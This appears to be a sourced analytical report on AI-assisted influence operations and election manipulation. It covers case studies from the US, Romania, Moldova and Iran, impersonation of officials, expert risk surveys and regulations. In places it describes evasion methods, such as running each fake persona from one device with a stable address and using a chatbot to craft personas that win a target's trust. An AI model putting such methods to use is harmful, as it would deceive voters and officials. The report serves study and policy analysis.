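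Many of the companies also sell tools for steering discussion. One product, whose name translates as "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign human commenters tasks and talking points and track their posts. Ohlberg found that most systems still depend on people and fully autonomous ones seem to be largely in testing.

These companies have a harder time abroad. In China, a client can have criticism deleted as well as drowned out, but on foreign platforms they generally can't have it deleted. Foreign platforms also look for coordinated accounts, so GoLaxy runs each persona from a single device, with a stable internet address and consistent waking hours. This makes personas harder to detect but more expensive to run in large numbers. The company struggled to create fake accounts on Facebook, complained of limited funding and described Western platforms as "uncontrolled overseas environments".

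This comparison gives the power view some support, because the same companies with similar software have more trouble where their clients don't control the platform. But the companies' staff also know less about foreign languages and audiences, which may explain part of the difference, and language models are likely to narrow that gap.

Surveillance exports could give China another source of personal data. Vanderbilt University reports that Geedge, the Chinese company whose files leaked soon after GoLaxy's, sold its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. These systems could let China secretly read the data they collect, but the leaked files don't show that this has happened.

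### The 2016 benchmark

The best attempt to measure a foreign operation's effect on voters is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). Eady and colleagues surveyed almost 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and identified which Russian posts could have appeared in each person's feed. They then checked whether people with more exposure changed their opinions or votes differently from people with less.

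They found no meaningful relationship. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Strong Republicans were exposed to roughly nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats and independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already supported Trump.

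The study covers only one platform and leaves out Russia's hacking and leaking of Democratic emails. It is strong evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a very small one. If an operation moves one voter in a thousand from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.2 percentage points. That change is too small for a survey of 1,500 people to detect, but it can decide a close race, and fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election.

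### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

Intelligence files that the president declassified described around 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also described influencers who were paid to promote Georgescu and did not label their videos as political advertising, and one supporter who gave about $381,000 to TikTok users. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The main vulnerability was the information ecosystem, specifically a platform that recommended the videos widely and did not enforce its own rules on political content. Nothing in the files suggests the campaign depended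 on profiles of individual voters.

The court's ruling mentions the non-transparent use of artificial intelligence, but the files contain much more about accounts and payments than about generated content. TikTok's recommendation system is also AI, and it probably contributed more than any chatbot.

Neither the court nor the intelligence services measured how many votes the campaign changed. Georgescu's sudden rise makes some effect plausible, but many Romanians were also angry with the established parties. After the authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025, George Simion, a nationalist ally, won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. Anger at the annulment may have helped Simion, so his result doesn't prove that Georgescu would have had the same support without TikTok. It is also uncertain who paid for everything. The Romanian news site Snoop reported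 that one influencer campaign that benefited Georgescu had begun with money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival.

The annulment would put the case in the top category of the Breakout Scale, no matter how many people the videos persuaded. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not cancel elections based on classified intelligence alone. An operator who wants Romanians to distrust their elections may gain more from an annulment than from the votes that led to it.

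### Moldova in 2025

Moldova's governing pro-European party won about 50% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats in the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, despite a large Russian-backed effort against it.

A BBC reporter joined part of this effort undercover. Organisers linked to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman, offered people about $170 a month to post pro-Russian content on TikTok and Facebook, and taught them to write it with ChatGPT. The BBC found at least 90 TikTok accounts, whose videos had drawn more than 23 million views since January. In a country of 2.4 million people, that is only roughly one view per inhabitant per month, and some of the viewers were presumably abroad or not real.

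AI helped people with no experience write propaganda. The operators relied on the information ecosystem and on poverty, which made a small monthly payment attractive. They had less access to television than before, because Moldova had suspended the licences of a dozen channels in 2022 and 2023 over pro-Russian coverage.

Nobody has measured how many votes the operation changed. The governing party won, so the operation failed to remove it, but the party's majority might have been larger without the operation. The authorities also barred two pro-Russian parties in the last days of the campaign, which makes the effect of the propaganda even harder to judge.

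### The US midterms of 2026

Before the American midterms on 3 November 2026, Russian groups produced fabricated claims about Democratic candidates, altered videos of celebrities and fake posts attributed to real news outlets, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) describes 16 videos in which a Russian network combined real footage of actors such as Julia Roberts with altered audio and CNN's logo. AI served mainly to make familiar people appear to say things they had not said. The operators relied on people's trust in celebrities and news brands, and everyone received the same videos.

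The network's videos had fewer viewers than their view counts indicated. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that found signs the counts were inflated. High counts can make a story look popular to the next viewer, and they may also impress the operators' employers.

American campaigns used generated content on a much larger scale. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that political groups spent $187 million promoting these ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and that Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of them. The Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the ads didn't sway voters. Javaid also notes that James Talarico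 won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes, including a fake accusation linked to Russia.

These results make a large effect unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Republicans might have done badly with any advertising, and Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning to use the technology.

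Open Measures' *After the Vote*, based on monitoring of online communities, found that the election results raised tensions among political groups but did not lead to disruption. This matters because the operators were partly trying to cause chaos, whoever won. But people can lose confidence in elections without doing anything disruptive.

The Trump administration had also weakened US defences by dismantling the State Department, FBI and federal cybersecurity agency teams that warned the public about foreign operations. Sources in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that cooperation with states and companies had weakened too. With fewer people looking, operations are more likely to go unnoticed, so the absence of an obvious disaster is weak evidence that the teams were unnecessary. Much of the public evidence now comes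 from technology companies and independent monitors, whose threat reports are the basis of *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026).

Voters could not rely on chatbots to check whether a video was real. The Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. They consistently rejected well-known conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even what they had made, according to Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

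An official assessment of the midterms may not settle much either. A classified review of the 2024 presidential election found no evidence that any foreign country had successfully interfered, according to anonymous sources cited in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). But intelligence agencies don't normally estimate how propaganda affects votes, and they explicitly declined to do so in their public report on Russian interference in 2016.

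| Election | Main vulnerability | What AI contributed | Effect on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 (Twitter) | Information ecosystem | Nothing comparable to today's tools; employees wrote the posts | Measured, and none detected |
| Romania, 2024 | Information ecosystem (TikTok and undeclared paid promotion) | Mostly TikTok's own recommendations | Not measured |
| Moldova, 2025 | Information ecosystem, combined with poverty | Text for paid amateurs | Not measured |
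| United States, 2026 | Information ecosystem (trust in celebrities and news brands) | Fake voices and video | Not measured |

Personal data had little visible role in any of these elections. Power mattered mostly in the official response. A court cancelled Romania's election and the Moldovan authorities removed parties from the ballot. Both steps had a more certain effect on voters' options than the propaganda did. The officials may have been right, but a government that wanted to stay in office could cite foreign manipulation to justify the same steps.

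### Iran's wartime propaganda

Iran used AI in its propaganda during the January 2026 protests and again after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February. In *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), Recorded Future considers this Iran's clearest strategic benefit from AI, though it thinks AI sped up existing methods without changing them much.

The best-known videos showed Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as Lego characters. Explosive Media, the group that made them, claims to be independent but told the BBC that the Iranian regime is a customer. The group takes about 24 hours to make a two-minute video. Iranian diplomatic accounts also published AI-generated jokes about American leaders, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted nearly a billion views in 50 days.

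That is far more attention than any covert operation in the companies' misuse records received. But the largest number in the Iranian case has little to do with manipulation, because a cartoon on an embassy's account is open propaganda. Its sponsor and purpose are clear, and viewers know they aren't watching the real Trump.

Other Iranian material was clearly deceptive. On 1 March, Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and a generated video of the ship on fire circulated with the claim. The analysis firm Cyabra found 47 fake accounts whose invented scenes of American funerals and distressed soldiers drew more than 40 million views. The first hours of a battle are a natural data void. Journalists can't reach the scene and armies keep their losses secret, so a generated picture can be the only one available.

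An operator can also build an audience before a war. One pro-Iranian account posed as a Hebrew-language missile-warning service during the conflict of June 2025, then turned openly to propaganda in 2026. Another network, which had been posting in favour of Scottish independence, switched to supporting the Iranian regime within 24 hours of the first strikes.

The fakes also damaged trust in genuine material. Iranian state television showed an AI-generated crowd of government supporters, and people also dismissed real photographs of pro-government gatherings as AI. This is a less familiar form of the liar's dividend, because it harmed the side that had been faking pictures.

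No study has isolated how these videos affected support for the war. Prices, casualties and ordinary news coverage also influenced opinion, and several of the most popular videos have an uncertain link to the Iranian state.

### Impersonating officials

Operators who target officials need to convince far fewer people. In September 2024, Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call after the caller asked politically loaded questions, including whether the senator supported firing long-range missiles into Russia.

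In 2025, a caller imitated the voice of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to contact senators, governors and business leaders. That summer, someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in voice and text messages. A State Department cable listed at least five targets, including three foreign ministers, and US officials described the attempts as unsuccessful. When the two cases became public, officials had not tied either to a foreign government, so the cases are better evidence that the method is available than that states rely on it.

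Personal data matters more in this kind of attack. Anyone can record a politician's voice from a speech, but an impostor also needs private phone numbers and some idea of who trusts whom. Wiles reportedly told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her phone. A contact list may therefore be more useful to an impostor than a detailed psychological profile.

Iranian hackers work similarly. Recorded Future cites Google's finding that one group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked it to invent a persona the target would respond to. An Iranian activist received a voice message that imitated a senior executive at the opposition broadcaster Iran International. In both examples, a profile helped the operator gain someone's trust rather than choose a political argument for that person.

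### Chatbots in Congress

An operator might also influence lawmakers without contacting them, through the chatbots their staff use. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* describes staff using chatbots to draft amendments, suggest hearing witnesses and write lawmakers' questions. One office filed a summary of an amendment to a defence bill with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

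The House bans staff from entering constituents' personal information into chatbots and from letting AI finalise legislation. Most of the staff who spoke to the newspaper didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of formal discipline. Some offices are stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training, can't use AI for final products such as speeches, and face unannounced checks.

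This exposes Congress in two ways. First, a false or slanted answer could enter a briefing and look like the staff's own research. The chatbot audits suggest this is most likely with narrow questions about foreign affairs, which congressional staff often have to look up. Second, the companies that make the chatbots have an interest in what Congress decides about AI.

The second risk is to personal data. One Republican aide uploaded years of contacts and text messages to a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. Someone who broke into that account would learn whom the aide trusts, what they discussed and how the aide writes, which is almost everything needed to impersonate the aide convincingly.

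The Washington Post does not report that anyone has used either weakness to manipulate a lawmaker. Staff have always relied on lobbyists' briefings and newspaper articles, and an experienced aide may catch a suspicious claim. The new risk is that one product could give hundreds of offices the same error on the same day.

### Are powerful people easier to manipulate than the public?

Officials probably resist any single attempt better than the average voter, because they have advisers, security staff and experience with people who want something from them. But an operator can easily target many officials. If an impostor contacts 200 officials and each has an independent 1% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. In an election, fooling one voter in 200 would rarely change the result.

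As in the port contract example, the operator's gain depends on what that official can do alone. An ambassador can reveal a negotiating position, but one member of Congress can't pass a law. Officials are therefore the weaker point only when the operator wants either a secret, or a decision that one person can make.

Published cases can't show how often attempts on officials succeed, because successful ones tend to stay hidden. Cardin's call became public because he noticed something was wrong.

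## How experts rank the dangers

Nobody has measured how often operators fool officials, or how manipulation changes as power becomes more concentrated over several years. On questions like these, the only evidence is often the opinion of people who study AI or the media. In surveys, these experts rank concentrated power near the top of their worries more consistently than any other vulnerability, and they rank privacy lower. But none of the surveys included a question about which vulnerability does most to make manipulation succeed.

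### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest ranking. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. This helps clear up misunderstandings without letting the most senior people sway everyone else. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

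The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. For each risk in their area of expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They scored each risk twice, first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards, then assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

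Without new safeguards, power centralisation and false information had nearly the same average severity, at 3.47 and 3.44. The estimated chance of catastrophe differed more, at 18.0% for power centralisation and 12.8% for false information.

These two measures can differ because an average doesn't show how experts spread their points. An expert who puts all 100 points on "severe" and one who splits them evenly between "substantial" and "catastrophic" both give an average of 4, but only the second sees any chance of catastrophe. On average, the panel expected similar harm from the two risks, but it thought catastrophe was more likely from power centralisation. That difference is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information).

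Three other risks scored slightly higher, at 3.49 each: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. The top five scores span only 0.05 points, so their order means very little.

In a separate question, all the experts saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have got 12.5%, so the experts chose power centralisation about twice as often as chance would predict. It led disinformation and influence, which got 22.1%, by three or four people.

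| Risk in the study | Closest candidate | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe with safeguards | Among experts' top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | Power structures | 3.47 | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | Information ecosystem | 3.44 | 5% to 10% | Outside the top five |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Surveillance capacity and information ecosystem together | Outside the top five | 5% to 10% | 22.1% |
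| Loss of consensus reality | Information ecosystem | Outside the top five | 5% to 10% | 21.6% |
| Loss of privacy | Personal data | Outside the top five | 5% to 10% | Outside the top five |

Loss of privacy didn't make the top five on either list, even though 106 of the experts claimed expertise in privacy and only 80 in power centralisation. Some experts did consider it fundamental. One put privacy and security first because exposed data lets attackers spread misinformation, commit fraud and manipulate people and elections. This is close to Véliz's view that data is the source of power.

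Power centralisation was one of only five risks whose estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% with safeguards. The estimate for competition between developers fell from 17% to 7%. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to benefit from it. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the safeguards vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work. The 11% estimate for power centralisation therefore shows only that these experts expect concentrated power to be hard to restrain.

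### What the experts were rating

The study wasn't designed to compare the four candidates, and its list of risks doesn't match them well. The worst mismatch is the item on disinformation, surveillance and influence, which also includes automated censorship and propaganda. An expert who fears facial recognition and one who fears fake news websites would both rate it highly, so the ratings can't separate concern about surveillance capacity from concern about the information ecosystem.

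This item combines several vulnerabilities, as the experts' comments show. One expert mentioned Samsung employees who had leaked chip designs to ChatGPT, a case of exposed data. The same expert cited the accusation that TikTok uses its algorithm to sway American teenagers, which concerns a platform owner's power. Another worried about software that monitors US government employees. A single rating could therefore reflect all four candidates.

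The other items also differ from the candidates they resemble:

- **False information** covers only falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread *inadvertently*. A chatbot's honest mistake about a medicine counts. A Russian fake counts only if an AI system passes it on by accident, as Gemini did with the Talarico story.
- **Power centralisation** means that power and resources collect around those who own or can use powerful AI, which leads to unfairly shared benefits and more inequality. Someone could rate it highly out of concern about wages without ever thinking of a state broadcaster.
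- **Loss of privacy** is mostly about AI systems that leak or infer personal information. Records that data brokers already sell are largely outside it.

Manipulation also appears in less obvious items. The description of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion, manipulation and political strategy alongside weapons development. The item on fraud and scams covers blackmail and the "targeted manipulation of beliefs or behavior", so it may be the closest match for cases where an operator uses personal data to compromise an official.

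The ranking also depends on how the list divides the subject. Disinformation and influence was chosen by 22.1% of the experts and loss of consensus reality by 21.6%, so between 22% and 44% chose at least one, depending on how many chose both. If the study had combined them into one item, "damage to the information ecosystem", that item could have come first. If it had split power into company power and government power, each might have dropped out of the top five.

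The severity scale is also a problem for anyone interested in elections, because its measure of damage to democratic norms counts "election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" as *minor* harm. Systematic voter suppression is substantial, an authoritarian takeover is severe, and only a global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule is catastrophic. The operations in Romania and Moldova would probably rate a 2 for their effect on democracy.

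A financial loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, instructed experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A risk could therefore get a high rating for its financial cost alone. One expert justified a high rating for false information by noting that scams already cost around $10 billion a year in Australia. Those losses are a good reason to worry about fraud, but they aren't evidence that propaganda changes votes.

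Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths rather than more than one million. If the scale had placed it there, the gap between power centralisation and false information could well have been wider.

### How far to trust the panel

The experts know a lot about AI risks, but they were not selected for a record of accurate predictions. Earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with such a record do. Some of the experts also volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues.

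Saeri and colleagues report that the panel's estimates were broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That margin is so wide that the panel's 18% estimate for a catastrophe from power centralisation would fall within it even if the true chance were 2%.

Inflated ratings distort a ranking only if some risks are inflated proportionally more than others. That could have happened here because respondents rated only subjects in which they claimed expertise, so different people rated each risk. People who have spent years on concentrated power may exaggerate its dangers more or less than privacy researchers exaggerate theirs. The question about top concerns mostly avoids this problem because everyone chose from the same list. Power centralisation came second on that question, so its high position doesn't depend only on specialists rating their own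 subject.

The ranking depends on who was on the panel. Of the 211 experts whose region the study reports, 167 were from North America or Europe, 17 from Asia and two from Africa. The panel therefore had very few people with direct experience of the places where this evidence is most needed, such as countries where the state owns the main news channels. Only 12 of the experts worked in government, so probably few had seen classified evidence of attempts to manipulate officials.

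The experts disagreed with each other too, especially about how likely the worst outcomes were. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record to learn from, such as power centralisation, than about risks like cybercrime. One expert argued that additional AI-generated falsehoods can do only limited harm, because people pay little attention to the news and already pick up plenty of misinformation from sources such as television. Simon and Altay make a similar argument, that the supply of misinformation was never the constraint.

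"Programmers, CEOs and ministers are just as vulnerable as end users," one expert wrote, because AI spycraft exploits fears and biases that everyone has. The panel as a whole gave its highest vulnerability ratings to AI users and members of the public, but those ratings covered both how exposed people are to a risk and how badly it would hurt them. A minister may be easy to deceive without suffering much personally, while the harm falls on the country.

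### Platform owners and generative AI

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, has surveyed researchers every year since 2023. Its respondents study how people get information and include political scientists, lawyers and computer scientists. The share of respondents who expected the information environment to get worse rose from 54% in 2023 to 63% in 2024, 72% in 2025 and about three-quarters in 2026.

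Researchers surveyed in 2024 were more worried about the people who control communication channels than about generative AI. In the survey of 412 researchers, reported in IPIE's *Global Information Environment Faces Escalating Threats, Experts Warn* (2024), the owners of social media platforms came out as the greatest threat, followed by governments, politicians and political parties. Even so, 63% thought that AI-generated text, images, voices and video had already harmed the information environment.

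A year later, in IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025), three-quarters of 438 researchers called the lack of platform accountability a big or extreme threat. The 2026 survey covered 470 experts in 71 countries. Unaccountable platforms were still the biggest concern, ahead of generative AI, according to the Social Science Research Council's announcement of the results, *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026* (2026). But concern about generative AI is growing, particularly about video.

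This supports the power view, with two reservations. The comparison is between people who control channels and a tool anyone can use, so it doesn't show that the owners' use of AI is harmless. X's feed algorithm, which moved some users towards the Kremlin's position on Ukraine, is an AI system, and a researcher worried about it might well have blamed the platform's owner rather than AI.

The surveys also asked only about threats to the information environment. A respondent who thought stolen medical records were the greatest danger to a country's officials had no natural place to say so. The results can therefore show what respondents think is damaging the information ecosystem, but not whether the ecosystem matters more than personal data or surveillance. If the respondents are right, power structures may be better understood as a cause of the ecosystem's problems than as a separate vulnerability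 to rank against it.

The researchers' own difficulties with platforms may affect their answers. In 2024, 77% worried that poor access to data was making the problems harder to understand and good policy harder to make. Platforms hold much of that data, and being refused it is a fair reason to call a company unaccountable, but it is also a frustration the general public doesn't share.

Only 17% of the people IPIE contacted in 2025 replied, and the most worried may have been the most likely to reply. Even in a random sample of that size, the share who expected things to get worse could easily be off by four percentage points, so the small rise between 2025 and 2026 may be due to chance. The rise of about 20 points since 2023 is too large to be explained by chance alone. It shows that pessimism has spread among the researchers who respond, but not how much the information environment has changed.

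### How the question changes the answer

Privacy ranks higher as a concern in surveys that don't make people choose between risks. In late 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, surveyed the American public and separately canvassed experts from around the world. Both groups considered how AI might affect each of a list of topics, and both were concerned about privacy, wealth inequality, and politics and elections.

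Respondents to a survey like that can express concern about both privacy and elections. The Delphi experts could name only three concerns, so an expert could consider the loss of privacy very serious and still leave it out in favor of something like biological weapons. The list also included many dangers that have nothing to do with manipulation. Privacy's absence from the top five is therefore weak evidence that experts consider personal data unimportant.

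Who was surveyed also matters. In IPIE's 2024 survey, 75% of researchers in "global majority" countries (roughly, those outside the rich West) were strongly pessimistic about the future of the information environment. Across the whole survey, 63% expected it to get worse. The Delphi panel had few members from global majority countries. More of them might have ranked the information items higher, but they might equally have ranked power higher, since many of their governments control much of the press.

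The time horizons also differ. The 2026 IPIE figure is about the next year, the Delphi study covered five years, and Imagining the Digital Future asked its experts about 2040. A short horizon should favour dangers that people can already see, such as fake videos, over slow ones, such as the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have found sudden security disasters easier to imagine than gradual social change, but those experts still ranked power centralisation high.

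The time horizon may matter less for generative AI. In IPIE's 2024 survey, 63% of researchers thought generative AI had already done harm, and 67% were worried about its growing impact over the following five years. These are different questions, but the answers suggest that most of the worried researchers thought existing technology was already harmful.

A risk can also deserve attention before it does any harm. One Delphi expert chose the loss of human agency as a top concern partly because the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes might come within the next five years. The experts had been asked about harm during those years, so this one was answering a different question. The same reasoning applies to power structures, because restraining a government is easier before it controls the courts. A ranking of which risks will do the most harm by 2030 could therefore differ from a ranking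 of which to work on before then.

### Expert concern and missing evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much more cautious than these surveys. It found limited systematic evidence of widespread AI manipulation, whereas almost two-thirds of the researchers in IPIE's 2024 survey believed that AI-generated content had already damaged the information environment.

The two groups of experts differ partly because they had different tasks. The safety report summarised published evidence, while the Delphi panel estimated what might happen by 2030, including outcomes nobody has seen before. It is consistent to think that AI manipulation has had little measurable effect so far and that there is a small but serious chance of something much worse.

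The belief that AI has already done harm is harder to reconcile with the evidence. IPIE's researchers may have been thinking of effects that a count of fakes would miss, such as the liar's dividend or a general loss of trust. They may also be right about harm that nobody can document because platforms won't share their data. Or they may be overestimating the harm. One Delphi expert wrote that AI in Russian and Ukrainian disinformation operations had already caused deaths, but gave no evidence in the comment. None of the studies of actual operations described so far has established such an effect.

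Expert opinion also shouldn't count as separate confirmation of the experiments and cases, because experts form their views partly by reading about them. In a Delphi study, they also read each other's arguments. Agreement among 200 people who know the same research is much weaker evidence than 200 independent observations. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, before the 2026 midterms and Anthropic's September 2026 report on influence operations.

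For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence than the surveys on whether a profile makes a political message more persuasive. The opinions of Saeri and colleagues' panel can't outweigh a direct comparison between chatbots with and without personal data. Expert opinion is more useful where experiments are impossible, as with the long-term effects of concentrated power. Here the surveys give some support to the theoretical arguments, because researchers from several fields, answering different questions, repeatedly named the people who control AI systems and platforms as a danger. The surveys provide almost no evidence about surveillance as a separate vulnerability, because the main study combined it with disinformation.

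A better survey would describe one operation and change one condition at a time. It could ask experts how much more likely a foreign operator would be to succeed if it had every voter's browsing history, if a friendly businessman owned the largest broadcaster, if it could monitor public reactions continuously, or if the country had no independent newsroom. It should then repeat the questions with a single official as the target. The answers would still be opinions, but they would address which vulnerability matters most.

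## Laws and safeguards as evidence of what can be fixed

A government can't decide where to focus its effort from expert surveys alone, because the choice also depends on which weaknesses it can fix. Governments and companies have tried remedies for all four candidate vulnerabilities. In the United States, limits on foreign access to personal data have fared best in court, while labels and warnings have the best experimental evidence. Very few of the remedies restrain a government or an owner who manipulates people through channels they already control.

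### Restricting the sale of personal data

Since 8 April 2025, a rule from the Department of Justice (2025) has banned or restricted deals that would give certain countries bulk data about Americans. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

The rule sets a minimum size for each kind of data. A broker may not sell a Chinese company the financial or health records of more than 10,000 Americans, or the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices. There is no minimum for data that the seller markets as being about federal employees or contractors. American companies that meet security requirements can still hire staff and suppliers linked to these countries.

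All this assumes that hostile states get data through business deals. The Department of Justice says they can buy it or gain access through commercial relationships, but they can also steal it or scrape it from the web, and many already hold a great deal. The rule also exempts records that American authorities make public. In July 2026, President Trump warned that China had tried to influence the 2020 election, but the Chinese actions he cited involved legally acquiring voter rolls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* The rule would probably not stop such acquisitions today.

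The rule's design does suit the strongest version of the personal-data argument, in which an operator compromises one official. A broker can't sell China even a short list of federal employees with gambling debts. But an operator who already knows the official's name could buy the same record as ordinary consumer data, through a front company in a country the rule doesn't list. Brokers must make foreign buyers promise not to pass the data on, but a front company can break that promise.

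Nobody has shown that the rule has made an operation less effective. Even perfect compliance would probably do little against mass persuasion, since profiles added less than half a point in the largest experiment. Any benefit is more likely to come from protecting officials, but successes and failures there tend to stay secret.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law

In 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American business or lose the US services that distribute and maintain the app. The government argued that China could use ByteDance to collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users, and that it could secretly change what the algorithm showed them. The first argument is about personal data and the second is mostly about power over a channel.

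In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law on the data argument alone. In American courts, a law that restricts speech because of its content must pass "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling reason and a narrow design. A law whose purpose is unrelated to content faces an easier test. It needs an important reason and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

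The data argument does not depend on what the videos are about, so the easier test applied to it. The manipulation argument is hard to make without referring to what people see. The justices avoided deciding which test applied to the manipulation argument, because they were satisfied that Congress would have passed the law to protect data alone.

They also didn't require much evidence. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting information. The Court answered that Congress may act on a reasonable prediction, even if China had not yet used ByteDance this way. The government said it feared that China would track federal employees, build dossiers for blackmail and spy on companies. All of these target particular people or firms rather than persuade the public.

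A federal appeals court had gone further a month earlier. The majority applied strict scrutiny and accepted both data collection and content manipulation as compelling reasons (Ginsburg and Srinivasan, 2024). Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Supreme Court did not endorse the content manipulation reason, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

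The decision shows that the US government can restrict foreign access to data more easily than it can restrict foreign control of a feed. It is therefore poor evidence that personal data is the more serious vulnerability. A law aimed only at covert manipulation might also survive a court challenge, but the justices left that open and stressed that their ruling was narrow.

### What became of TikTok

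Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 a new company took over TikTok's American business. *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a press release from Silver Lake, one of the investors, says the company is responsible for securing American users' data, the apps and the algorithm. Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX would each hold 15%, ByteDance 19.9%, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors 30.1%.

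Ownership of the algorithm changed less. Legis1, summarising an analysis by the Congressional Research Service, says ByteDance still owns the underlying intellectual property and licenses a copy to the new company. The new company is supposed to retrain that copy on American users' data. Tech Policy Press reports that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone or block updates from ByteDance's technology. Advertising and e-commerce stay with a separate ByteDance business, and some American staff moved there, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*.

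Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, finds that the TikTok deal looks a lot like one that ByteDance proposed years ago. US officials rejected that proposal as inadequate but were satisfied with this one. The Justice Department concluded in July that TikTok was no longer a national security threat, and on 11 August the White House lifted its ban on the app on federal devices, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026). Masnick, Bode and Gellis of Techdirt dispute the legal reasoning because ByteDance still owns part of the company and users kept the same app.

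It is unclear whether the change made Americans harder to manipulate. Senator Ed Markey (2026) complained in a letter to the new company's president that, after four months, the company had disclosed little about its safeguards against manipulation of the algorithm. Outside researchers could compare what the feed recommended before and after the retraining, but they would need data that the company controls.

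The sale also gave new owners the same power over the feed that the old ones had. Masnick describes the new owners as friends of Trump. If he is right, Americans may now be less exposed to Beijing and more exposed to their own government. The experiment on X's algorithm found political effects, and X has always had American owners.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union regulates large platforms regardless of who owns them. Bentzen lists the Digital Services Act among the EU laws relevant to AI-enabled manipulation. The act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, reduce those risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

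Eleven days after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential vote, the European Commission began investigating whether TikTok had done enough to protect the election. An investigation that starts after a vote can't protect voters in that election, but it may change how platforms prepare for the next one.

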